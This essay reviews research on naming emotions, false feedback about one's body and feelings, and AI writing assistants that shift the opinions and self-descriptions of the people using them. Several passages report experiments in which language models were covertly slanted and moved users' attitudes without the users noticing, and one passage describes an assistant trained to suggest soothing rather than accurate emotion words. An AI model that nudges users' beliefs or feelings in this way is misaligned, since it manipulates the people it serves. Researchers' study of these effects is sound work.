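Therapists often ask clients to say what they feel before working on it. *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies* (Nook, Satpute and Ochsner, 2021) tested whether naming the feeling first helps. In the first study, 80 people rated 24 unpleasant pictures and then saw them again in one of four groups. One group only looked. Another said aloud the main emotion they felt, in any word they liked. A third reappraised each picture by silently inventing a story that made it less upsetting, and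 the fourth named their emotion and then reappraised.

Reappraisal alone lowered unpleasant feeling by 1.66 points on a seven-point scale. When people named the emotion before reappraising, the feeling fell by only 0.63 points. Naming alone left it almost unchanged, with a rise of 0.03 points.

The people who named and reappraised had to do both in the 12 seconds each picture was on screen, so they had less time to think of a story. A second study, with 60 people, gave everyone two six-second windows, one for naming or looking and one for regulating or looking. It also included mindful acceptance, in which people acknowledge a feeling and let it go. Naming still made both techniques less effective, but only by about a quarter of a point. Lack of time could explain part of the much larger gap in the first study.

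Nook and colleagues suggest that naming a feeling may "crystallize" it, so that someone who has called her reaction to a picture "disgust" has settled on one interpretation and finds it harder to think of another. They also consider a simpler explanation, that finding a word takes effort and leaves people less motivated for the next task.

Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026) repeated the first study online with 111 people and again with 115 in *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*. They suspected naming might need time to work, so they also asked participants to rate the pictures again one to two days later. Reappraisal alone lowered unpleasant feeling by 1.32 points in one study and 0.68 in the other. Among people who typed the name of their emotion first, reappraisal had no detectable effect in either study. Naming alone left people feeling slightly worse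 (by 0.19 points) than at the start in both studies, although they did not differ significantly from people who only looked at the pictures twice.

After a day or two, neither naming nor reappraisal had a detectable effect. These studies kept the 12-second limit, and typing a word takes longer than saying it, so participants probably had even less time to reappraise than in the original. The result is also hard to reconcile with an experiment by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019), in which naming an emotion before regulating it helped one of two groups. Nook and colleagues write that the healthy participants benefited, but Ariely and colleagues write that the participants with borderline personality disorder did.

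If an AI tool for cognitive reframing has the user name her emotion before offering a kinder reading of the event, it follows the order that Nook and colleagues tested. Their results are a reason to try leaving out the naming step, or at least to leave some time after it. The results are weaker evidence about therapy that lasts for months. Nook and colleagues think that naming might interfere with reframing within seconds but still help in the long run, as people come to understand their emotions and fit them into a coherent story.

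Research on expressive writing, in which people write at length about upsetting experiences, gives some support to this idea. In a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), Guo found that such writing reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress, with a delay. Ariely and colleagues point out that it often has no immediate benefit and can worsen people's mood at first. But a person who writes for twenty minutes about a quarrel also remembers it, explains it and perhaps sees the other side, so Guo's result cannot be credited to naming emotions alone.

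### Who chose the word, and whether it fitted

Researchers have seldom treated the source of the words as important in itself, but it varies from experiment to experiment.

| Study | What people named | Who supplied the words | Effect on reported feelings or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory | Their own feeling | Researchers offered two | Less distress at intense pictures, more at mild ones |
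| Herbert and colleagues | "My fear" or "his fear" | Researchers supplied the phrase | Higher arousal ratings after "my fear", but only with an instruction to get in touch with feelings |
| Liang and Lin | A picture's emotional tone | Researchers offered two | Same as viewing |
| Kircanski and colleagues | Their own fear, and the spider | Participants | Same fear as in other groups |
| Nook and colleagues | Their own feeling | Participants | None from naming alone |
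| Ariely and colleagues | Their own feeling | Participants | Slightly worse than at the start, but similar to looking |

In these studies, people sometimes reported feeling better after choosing one of two labels, but never after finding their own words. Nook and colleagues suggest that choosing a label may require less thought about the picture than producing one, which may partly explain why their results differ from earlier ones. But the studies also differ in their pictures, timing and comparison tasks, so the pattern is only tentative evidence that the way people label a feeling matters.

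Torre and Lieberman's review suggests that supplied labels might help because they reduce the number of options, make suitable words easier to find, and require less introspection. All three are advantages if the only goal is to calm someone down. In a diary, though, introspection is much of the point, and a label that lets the woman avoid thinking about the call also keeps her from finding out what bothered her.

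*You Name It* (Shamay-Tsoory and Levy-Gigi, 2021) makes the most direct comparison of chosen and received labels. In each of 74 romantic couples, one partner looked at unpleasant pictures and the other acted as a helper. The viewer rated her distress after only looking at a picture, after choosing a label for her own reaction, and after seeing a label her partner had chosen for her. The partner's label lowered distress more than her own choice did, and it worked better the more empathic the partner was.

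This suggests that AI suggestions could help if people benefit simply because someone else chooses the word. But people may benefit because their partner is paying attention to them, as the role of empathy suggests. According to Ariely and colleagues, Sahi and colleagues (2023) found something similar for reappraisal. When peers guided people to a new interpretation, negative feelings were still lower 24 hours later, but when people reinterpreted on their own, the benefit had gone. Neither experiment included a label that people believed a machine had chosen, which would help to separate the effect of the word from that of the relationship.

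It is even less clear whether the word has to be accurate. Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory write that the benefit of labeling depends on the act of naming, not on its accuracy. Their own experiments could not test this, because participants rated the accuracy of the labels they chose at 4.72 out of 5 on average, leaving too few poor labels to compare with the good ones. Knowles (2017) notes in *Affect labeling of discrete negative emotions as a mechanism of emotion regulation* that related and unrelated labels have both been effective in different experiments. If an unrelated word can lower distress, a drop in distress is poor evidence that the chosen word fits the feeling.

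None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people a fitting or an ill-fitting word for their own feeling and compared the results. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Participants could describe an upsetting event and rate twenty emotion words for how well each fits. A day later, half would see their event summed up with the word they had rated highest, and the other half with a word they had rated near the bottom. If both groups calmed down equally, fit would not matter for relief.

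### Forced choices and scales

Having to choose between two words can also change how people judge an emotion. In 2016, Satpute, Nook, Ochsner and colleagues showed participants faces that ranged in small steps from calm to fearful. Sometimes participants had to call a face either calm or fearful, and sometimes they placed it on a continuous scale. Having to choose a category shifted the point at which they began to see fear. A similar shift occurred when people judged whether their own reactions to pictures were neutral or bad. The shifts went along with changes in the amygdala and the anterior insula, regions involved in emotional responses, so they may have been more than a habit of pressing one button.

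The faces near the middle of the series leave the most room for such a shift, and a feeling like "off" is similar. If an app asks the woman whether she is guilty or angry, she has to label an in-between feeling as one or the other. A scale for each emotion would let her record a little of both. Apple's diary app uses both formats, with a slider and a list of words. The comparison of categories with scales does not show that scales are more accurate, because a scale labelled "guilt" also puts the idea of guilt into her head.

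### Emotional granularity

Some people consistently tell their emotions apart more finely than others, an ability psychologists call emotional granularity or emotion differentiation. To measure it, psychologists usually ask people to rate several emotions on many occasions, often on a phone over a week or two, and look at whether the ratings rise and fall together. They seldom ask people how well they know their feelings, since someone who lumps her emotions together may not be aware of it.

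Suppose two women rate their guilt and anger from 0 to 7 on four evenings:

| Evening | Woman A: guilt | Woman A: anger | Woman B: guilt | Woman B: anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Thursday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Woman A's two ratings rise and fall almost together, with an intraclass correlation (the usual statistic) of about 0.94. She seems to use both words to mean "bad". Woman B's correlation is 0, so you can't predict how angry she was on an evening from how guilty she felt. She has the higher granularity. Real studies use more emotions and more occasions, and usually calculate the score separately for pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

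The score can't show whether a person fails to tell her feelings apart or really does have them at the same time. Woman A might feel both guilty and angry, for instance, because every call with her mother ends in a quarrel.

People with high granularity tend to have better mental health. In a 2015 review, Kashdan, Barrett and McKnight linked high granularity to less binge drinking, aggression and self-injury among people in distress. Nook and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which teenagers who had trouble identifying their emotions precisely were at greater risk of emotional disorders when under stress. These are correlations. Precise naming might help people cope, but severe distress might also make it harder to tell one bad feeling from another.

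Knowing or using many emotion words is different from distinguishing between emotions. A diary full of "resentful", "ashamed" and "disheartened" does not show that its author can tell these feelings apart. Vine and colleagues found that people with a broader vocabulary for negative emotions reported more distress, and DeLap and colleagues found a similar pattern among adolescents. Perhaps people who often feel bad have more reason to use the words.

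An AI assistant could easily make a diary look more precise about emotions than its writer is. If it suggests "guilty" on Monday and "resentful" on Tuesday, and she accepts both because they sound plausible, her entries will vary more even though she still just feels bad. To find out whether suggestions improve her emotional granularity, researchers would have to collect her ratings on days when she writes without the assistant. Suggestions could also reduce her granularity, since an assistant that suggested guilt whenever she mentioned her mother might teach her to overlook the evenings when she was angry.

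### Why feeling better does not show that the word was right

Suppose the woman rates her distress as 6 before accepting "I felt guilty for setting a boundary with my mother" and as 4 afterwards. Her ratings alone wouldn't show why it fell. She may have recognised her guilt and felt relieved. Almost any emotion word might have had this effect, in which case "angry" would have worked just as well. The reassuring phrase "setting a boundary" may have helped her reappraise what she had done. Or her distress may simply have faded in the ten minutes since she started writing.

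Feeling more distressed after naming a feeling is also poor evidence that the word was wrong. Participants in Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory's study felt worse after labeling mild pictures, even though they thought the labels were accurate. Someone who writes "I resent her" for the first time may feel worse because it is true.

Developers could easily make the mistake of training an assistant to suggest whichever words are followed by the best mood ratings. The assistant would learn to soothe people, and it would describe their feelings correctly only when the correct word was also the soothing one. To avoid this, developers would need evidence about the feeling besides its strength, such as whether the woman wanted to apologise or complain before she saw any suggestion.

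## What happens when people are told what they feel or who they are

If a woman accepts her diary app's suggestion of "guilty" and tells her sister the next day that she felt guilty, the app may have influenced her, or it may have guessed right. Psychologists can separate these possibilities by giving people made-up information about themselves. A person who comes to agree with it has probably not recognised a truth about herself. Researchers have tried this with heartbeats, voices and questionnaire answers, and more recently with software that interprets bodily signals.

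### False heartbeats

In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins had men look at pictures of naked women while hearing what they believed were their own heartbeats. The men found a picture more attractive if the supposed heartbeat had sped up or slowed down. Valins argued that believing one's heartbeat is changing can affect behaviour, whatever the heart is really doing. *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972) describes three follow-up experiments, which measured people's actual bodily responses more closely, examined the role of attention and used unpleasant pictures. Attention matters because a change in rhythm might simply make people look harder at a picture.

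Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, used touch instead of sound. Forty people rated the emotion in faces from −4 (strongly negative) to 4 (strongly positive). Meanwhile, a device on each person's wrist pulsed so faintly that people could feel it only if they paid attention. For 20 seconds at a time, the pulses came 20% faster than the participant's heart, 20% slower or at about the same rate, or stopped.

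On average, the pulses made no difference to the ratings. The researchers found an effect only in how ratings changed over the five faces in each 20-second block. From one face to the next, ratings of angry and frightened faces became about 0.2 points more negative with the fast pulse and about 0.14 points milder with the slow pulse. The researchers suspect that the previous block still influenced the first ratings in each new one, which would have hidden the effect in the averages.

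Participants' hearts did not speed up or slow down to match the pulse, so a real change in heart rate can't explain the result. But pulses at the participant's own rate also made ratings of happy faces less positive, by about 0.2 points per face. This drop is hard to explain if people were only inferring from the device that their hearts were racing or calm.

These participants rated other people's faces, but Patchitt and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people reported their own anxiety during a socially stressful task. Those who felt wrist pulses slower than their resting heart rate reported less anxiety than those who felt none. Their skin conductance was also lower, which suggests that the feeling changed as well as the report, since people can't easily sweat less to please an experimenter. However, because the comparison group felt no pulses, the slow, steady vibration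 might have soothed people even if they didn't take it for a heartbeat.

False heartbeats may even affect pain, which Moran considers much less responsive to belief than emotions are. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta and colleagues played people false heart sounds before giving them electric shocks, and changed both their pain judgements and their heart rates. The journal eLife assessed the evidence as "rather solid", but said that more participants and a measure of actual pain after the shock would have strengthened the study.

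### Hearing oneself sound happy or sad

In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had participants read a short story aloud while hearing their own voice through a headset. Software made the voice sound happier, sadder or more afraid without changing the words.

The changes to the voice were subtle. According to *DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017), the software's happy setting raises the pitch by half a semitone and brightens the tone, the sad setting lowers the pitch and darkens the tone, and the frightened setting adds a tremble. The software delays the voice by less than a fiftieth of a second, so speakers can carry on normally.

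The great majority of participants didn't notice that their voices had been altered. Even so, their emotional state moved towards the emotion they heard, as measured by both their own ratings and their skin conductance. In line with self-perception theory, Aucouturier and colleagues think that people learn how they feel partly by listening to themselves.

This is stronger evidence that the participants' feelings changed than ratings alone could give. They didn't know they had been made to sound sad, so they could hardly have reported sadness to please the experimenter, and their skin conductance changed as well. But a sad voice might lower a listener's mood even if it belonged to a stranger, so the participants' mood could have changed without their drawing any conclusion about themselves.

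The closest equivalent in a diary is a rewrite that keeps the facts but changes the tone, as the "expressive" mode in Pixel Journal might. But the diary writer knows she asked for the rewrite, while most of Aucouturier's participants took the altered voice for their own. Katsumi Watanabe, one of the researchers, thinks the method could possibly treat mood disorders. In Lund University's *The way you sound affects your mood*, he suggests that people could retell emotional memories in an altered voice. This would be a kind of reframing that doesn't change the patient's words.

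### Altered answers and choice blindness

People can also fail to notice that someone has changed what they said. In what psychologists call choice blindness, a person doesn't notice that what she gets differs from what she chose. In the best-known experiment, participants choose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter uses sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and many explain why they picked it.

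Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, changed some of people's answers to questions about a short film by covering the originals with removable stickers, and asked them to justify the new answers. Most participants did not notice the change.

Symptoms are closer to feelings than films are. In *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011) had healthy people rate their psychological symptoms, then falsely told them they had rated two of the symptoms fairly high. The researchers interviewed participants to check whether they noticed, and had them repeat the questionnaire immediately and a week later. The researchers concluded that the false information increased symptom reporting.

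Critics can object that participants may notice a false answer but let it pass out of politeness, or guess what the experimenter wants and supply it. *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* used a computer to deliver the false information to try to reduce this pressure. Eighty people completed a symptom checklist, and a program then showed them what looked like an analysis of their ratings. It showed four ratings correctly and raised two others by two points.

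Forty-nine people, 66% of those counted, accepted both false ratings, and 35 of them made up explanations for symptoms they had not reported at that strength. When all the participants filled in the checklist again, those who had accepted the false ratings sharply raised their scores for these symptoms. Their scores for the other symptoms rose only moderately, as did the scores of people who had rejected the false ratings. But the people who accepted the ratings may already have differed from the others, for instance by being less sure how bad their symptoms were.

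*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports evidence against the idea that these people had simply forgotten their first answers. Participants gave sympathy ratings, saw altered versions and later tried to recall the originals. The vast majority gave answers consistent with their original ratings, and those who had missed the alteration remembered as well as those who had caught it.

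The two results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Someone can remember rating her tiredness as mild and still decide it is worse than she thought after explaining to an experimenter why it is severe. Similarly, a woman who remembers first typing "off" may still have changed her mind about what she felt. Comparing her memory of the draft with the draft would not reveal that change.

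In *Symptom Self-Reports Are Susceptible to Misinformation*, Merckelbach, Dalsklev and colleagues altered people's symptom ratings in both directions and found that raising a rating seemed to influence people more than lowering it. Healthy volunteers may have little room to report fewer symptoms, which could partly explain the difference. If the same is true of emotions, an assistant that overstates a user's distress could influence them more than one that understates it.

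In another experiment from the same work, the researchers told 50 students that a slight majority of their peers regularly had certain symptoms, without making any claim about the individual student. When the students repeated the checklist, their ratings of other symptoms fell, but their ratings of these symptoms did not.

In *Writing about chronic fatigue increases somatic complaints*, Jelicic, Frederix and Merckelbach asked participants to imagine that they or a friend had chronic fatigue syndrome and to write a made-up story about how it affected daily life. Other participants wrote about why they had chosen their course of study. Those who wrote about fatigue then reported more physical complaints on a standard checklist.

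The participants knew the story was fiction and chose their own words, so the experiment is evidence that writing on an assigned theme can influence how people later describe themselves. An assistant can also set a theme by asking an open question. If the assistant asks a user what has been making her so tired, she may report more tiredness, even though it wrote none of her entry.

### Software that interprets a person's body

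Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, studied devices that offer people an interpretation of their emotions. They first surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many respondents expected such a system to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

In an experiment, researchers gave 64 people feedback based on their skin conductance. They told some that the system showed how "alert and engaged" they were, and others that it showed how "stressed" they were. A control group saw the feedback without an interpretation. Both descriptions were plausible because skin conductance can rise in either state.

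The description significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. They had ways of testing the system but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

Of the experiments so far, this one is the closest to an assistant suggesting a word for the user's feeling. The participants had a real bodily response, and the researchers varied what the system called it. They measured what participants said about their emotions, so those in the "stressed" group may have become more stressed or may only have come to describe the same state differently. According to the theory of constructed emotion, the word could have had both effects.

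The belief that the system knew better also matters for diary apps. If the woman assumes an assistant has detected something hidden in her sentence about her mother's call, she may defer to a guess based on what other people usually write.

### Chatbots and the self-concept

AI may influence how people see themselves without telling them anything about themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 US adults rate themselves on 20 personality traits, chat with GPT-4o and rate themselves again. They randomly assigned half to personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half to impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

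To measure the chatbot's personality, the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. They then added up the differences between each participant's ratings and the chatbot's:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |s_i - a_i|$$

Here, $s_i$ is the participant's rating of herself on trait $i$, and $a_i$ is the chatbot's average rating of itself, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller $D$ after the conversation means the participant's self-description has moved closer to the chatbot's.

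Among people who discussed personal topics, $D$ fell from 4.19 to 3.83, a small effect (d = −0.22). This means the typical gap on each of the 20 traits shrank from about 21 percentage points to 19. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, the gap shrank by less than one point, which was not statistically significant. The personal conversations therefore narrowed the gap by about one percentage point per trait more than the impersonal ones did.

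People's ratings also changed a lot for other reasons. Between the two questionnaires, the average participant changed each rating by about eight points, up or down. The net movement towards the chatbot across both groups was a little over one point.

Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Only 13 of 1,919 conversational turns explicitly mentioned any of the traits, so the chatbot was not simply telling people what they were like. Participants' self-descriptions also became slightly more similar to one another, as one would expect if they all moved towards the same chatbot.

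Li and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's personality, so they can't show that a gloomier chatbot would have made people describe themselves as gloomier. People might rate themselves more favourably after talking about their hopes with a friendly partner, and this would look like alignment if GPT-4o also rated itself favourably. Li and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved towards a general stereotype of AI rather than towards GPT-4o. Human conversation partners can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues based their design on an experiment by Welker and colleagues, in which two people's self-concepts converged after a single conversation.

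The traits were also broader than a feeling about one phone call. A person can come to see herself as slightly more cheerful in general and still think she was angry on Sunday. Experiments on opinion shift, in which an assistant's suggestions favour one side of an issue, test more directly whether people's beliefs change when they accept suggested words in their own writing.

### Learning an AI's bias

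If an AI system repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, people may begin to make it before they see the system's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier. The first 50 participants called 53% of the sets sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these slightly biased answers, and it classified 65% of the sets as sad.

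A new group then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's judgement of the same faces, also changed. They had called 49.9% of the sets sad before working with the AI, and this rose to 56.3% while they worked with it and 61.4% in the last block. They had therefore learned the AI's bias and were not merely accepting its answers.

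People who saw other people's answers did not become more biased in this way. When the researchers told participants that the AI's answers came from a human, the bias grew, but less than when participants knew the answers came from an AI. Part of the influence therefore came from what people believed about AI.

These participants were judging strangers' faces, and the researchers could calculate a correct answer for each set. People usually have far more information about their own feelings than anyone can get from a half-second glimpse, and a feeling like "off" may have no correct answer. This limits what studies of emotional judgement, including this one, can show about how people describe their own feelings.

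Its design could still improve the experiment imagined earlier, in which an assistant suggests "guilty" or "angry" at random. People could name their feelings each evening before seeing a suggestion. If those who usually received "guilty" began to name guilt more often in these unaided answers, they would have learned to label their feelings as the assistant does.

### How long the changes last

Most of these experiments measured people during or soon after the procedure. The effects of the wrist pulses developed within seconds, and if Patchitt and colleagues are right about the carry-over between blocks, each new pulse's influence soon replaced that of the old one. Li and colleagues describe the shifts in self-concept as short-term and leave open whether they last or build up over repeated conversations.

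Correcting a false self-description may not undo its effects. In *Exaggerating psychopathology produces residual effects that are resistant to corrective feedback*, Merckelbach, Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues gave two groups of 15 people a scenario in which they could exaggerate symptoms. Both groups scored higher on a symptom questionnaire than a control group of 15. The researchers then sympathetically confronted one group about whether its answers were valid, but some of the effect remained. The groups were too small to estimate precisely how much. The participants had also chosen to exaggerate, which is different from accepting a suggestion in good faith.

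Evidence from a much more realistic setting is partly reassuring. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025) analyses a randomised trial in which people who scored at least moderately high on an online depression questionnaire received automatic feedback or none. None had a current diagnosis or treatment, and almost 40% were false positives. Even so, feedback did not make participants' depression or their emotional response to their symptoms more likely to get worse.

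The exception was suicidal thinking, which was more likely to worsen within a month among people who received standard feedback than among those who received none. The analysis does not report this increase for individually tailored feedback.

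## How writing with AI suggestions shifts opinions

Opinion shift is a move in a writer's stated attitude towards the side an assistant favours. It is easiest to measure on public issues, because people with and without an assistant can answer the same survey question. The largest experiments deal with subjects such as social media and the death penalty, so applying their results to feelings requires further argument.

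Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show that writing with AI suggestions can shift people's opinions. They asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested completions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI large language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

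People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side its suggestions supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose suggestions were favourable to social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The suggestions had a small effect on survey answers (0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations), less than half their effect on the texts (0.5).

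### A shift of nearly half a point

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first, in which 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second saw GPT-3.5 completions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and could insert them with the Tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose.

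On average, the people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided writers, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"). This could mean that about half the group moved one step, such as from "not sure" to the next answer, or that fewer people moved further.

The list had a weaker effect than the completions. If the assistant had influenced people only by giving them new arguments, the list should have worked about as well. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. The researchers later attributed part of that influence to people working the assistant's views into their own essays. Timing may also have contributed, since people given the list saw the arguments once, before they began writing,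 while the others saw them whenever they paused.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and according to Dolan their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci takes this to mean that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. But these people chose to accept nothing, so they may already have differed from the others. Jakesch and colleagues found that writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted less, so the 30% may have included many opponents of testing. Comparing them with all the unaided writers would then make the shift look smaller than it was. The 30% may equally have included many supporters who already had good arguments, which would make the shift look larger. A fairer test would show suggestions to a randomly chosen group who could not insert them.

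In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues had asked about earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant could already have influenced the answers. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, which now ran on GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, and the control group did not.

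About three-quarters of participants with an AI assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected a warning to help, as warnings sometimes do against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift in their opinions.

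A writer who has been warned that the assistant is biased still has difficulty correcting for the bias, because she would have to work out what she would have written and thought without the assistant.

### Judging a sentence before finishing a thought

*Reactive Writers* describes what people do when a suggestion appears. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while playing back recordings of their sessions. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so the logs help explain that experiment's result but do not independently confirm it.

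Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often when the writer was still working out what to say. One trained writer complained, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than deciding what they thought about social media. Many accepted anything that did not contradict them. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits, but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

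People then edited the sentences they had accepted. They shortened them, replaced "however" with "but" and added examples from their lives, but usually kept the central idea. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt a need to explain why they had said it and wrote about a personal experience. Similarly, after accepting the suggestion that she felt guilty, the woman with the diary might write about the silence after she said no. Her entry would then contain evidence of guilt in her own words.

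The interviewees felt in control throughout, since they could reject or delete any sentence. One noticed drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could always delete the sentences. But the interviewees couldn't choose which ideas the assistant would show them. Two said that after several good suggestions, they began pressing Tab before reading the whole suggestion.

In the logs, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. They had suggestions on screen for around 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that if they had paused only as much as unaided writers, suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds, so they probably spent much of the difference reading and judging the suggestions.

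Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering that topic in their essays. When the researchers counted only the words participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this association probably arises because language models tend to continue topics the writer has already begun. But the researchers randomly assigned participants to a favourable or a critical assistant, and the two groups wrote about different topics, roughly in line with what each assistant suggested. People who accept none of the suggested text can therefore still take an idea from it and write about that idea in their own words. Some interviewees did this to argue against the idea.

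People sometimes prefer AI wording to their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written themselves. This preference doesn't show whether the assistant found good words for an opinion they already held, as Collingwood says a poet does for a reader, or gave them a slightly different opinion that they liked better.

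### Three explanations, and what each predicts for feelings

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not establish why attitudes changed. She named three possible explanations from older research on how writing or speaking for a position can change a person's mind. Each leads to a different prediction about a writer who accepts a suggested word for her own feeling.

**Cognitive dissonance** is the discomfort people feel when something they have freely done conflicts with what they believe. They can reduce it by changing the belief. If the woman knows she was angry with her mother but writes that she felt guilty, she might resolve the conflict by deciding that she did feel guilty. This predicts the largest change in people who had a clear feeling and accepted a word that contradicts it, because a vague feeling is harder to contradict. Dissonance should also be weaker in a diary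 than in a message to her sister, because she can delete a diary entry before anyone reads it.

The interviews give this explanation limited support. Most people accepted suggestions because they broadly agreed with them, so they can't have felt much conflict.

In self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, opinions can shift without discomfort. Bem thought that people whose inner cues are weak or ambiguous infer their feelings from what they do, much as an outside observer would. Someone who read the woman's diary would conclude that she felt guilty, and if she could detect only that she felt "off", she might draw the same conclusion from the same sentence. The theory therefore predicts that suggested wording will have the most influence when feelings are faint or mixed, and little when they are unmistakable, as in a panic attack.

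An observer who knew that an app had written the sentence would give it less weight, and so should the woman. But if she feels in control, as the interviewees did, and thinks of the sentence as her own choice, she has no reason to discount it.

**Biased scanning** is a lopsided search of memory. A person who writes in favour of testing thinks of reasons for it, which then come to mind first when she answers the survey. Similarly, the word "guilty" might remind the woman of her mother's silence and a birthday she missed last year, but not of the remark that annoyed her. This can happen even if she doesn't accept the word. The effect should be largest when her memories of the call could support more than one emotion, and smaller once she has also thought about the other emotions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts,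 which would help against biased scanning in particular.

| Explanation | Whose belief about a feeling should move most | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Writers with a clear feeling who accept a word that contradicts it | Deleting the sentence, or having had no choice about it |
| Self-perception | Writers with a vague feeling who accept the word | Seeing which words came from the assistant |
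| Biased scanning | Writers whose memories fit several feelings, whether they accept the word or not | Recalling evidence for other feelings before answering |

Biased scanning most easily explains the shift among people who accepted no suggestions. Self-perception can explain it only if these people wrote the assistant's ideas in their own words and then inferred their opinions from their essays, which is plausible given the logs. Jakesch and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant changed opinions by changing behaviour, partly because people who accepted many suggestions were strongly influenced. That evidence is weak, since these people were also more likely to have agreed with the assistant beforehand. More than one explanation may be right, and their relative importance could differ between opinions and feelings.

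### When the text is about the writer

Two experiments looked at people's descriptions of themselves rather than public issues. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to possible guests on a site for hosting travellers. Everyone had an assistant based on GPT-2, an older model. The researchers had trained three versions on real host profiles. One tended to suggest sentences about hobbies, another about work and the third about hospitality.

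People with the hobby version wrote an average of 20 words about their interests, compared with 10 for those with the hospitality version and 7 for those with the work version. People with the work version wrote 14 words about their work and education, while the others wrote about 6. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for how many suggested words people had accepted. The amount people wrote about hospitality varied less, probably because anyone writing to guests will mention it.

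All of these introductions could have been true. A nurse who likes climbing can truthfully mention either first. But the assistant influenced which true things people said, and over months of diary entries that influence could matter a good deal. If an assistant often brought up the woman's mother, her mother would become a prominent subject in the diary. Citing self-perception theory, Poddar and colleagues suggest that a change in how people describe themselves might change how they think about themselves, but they did not measure this.

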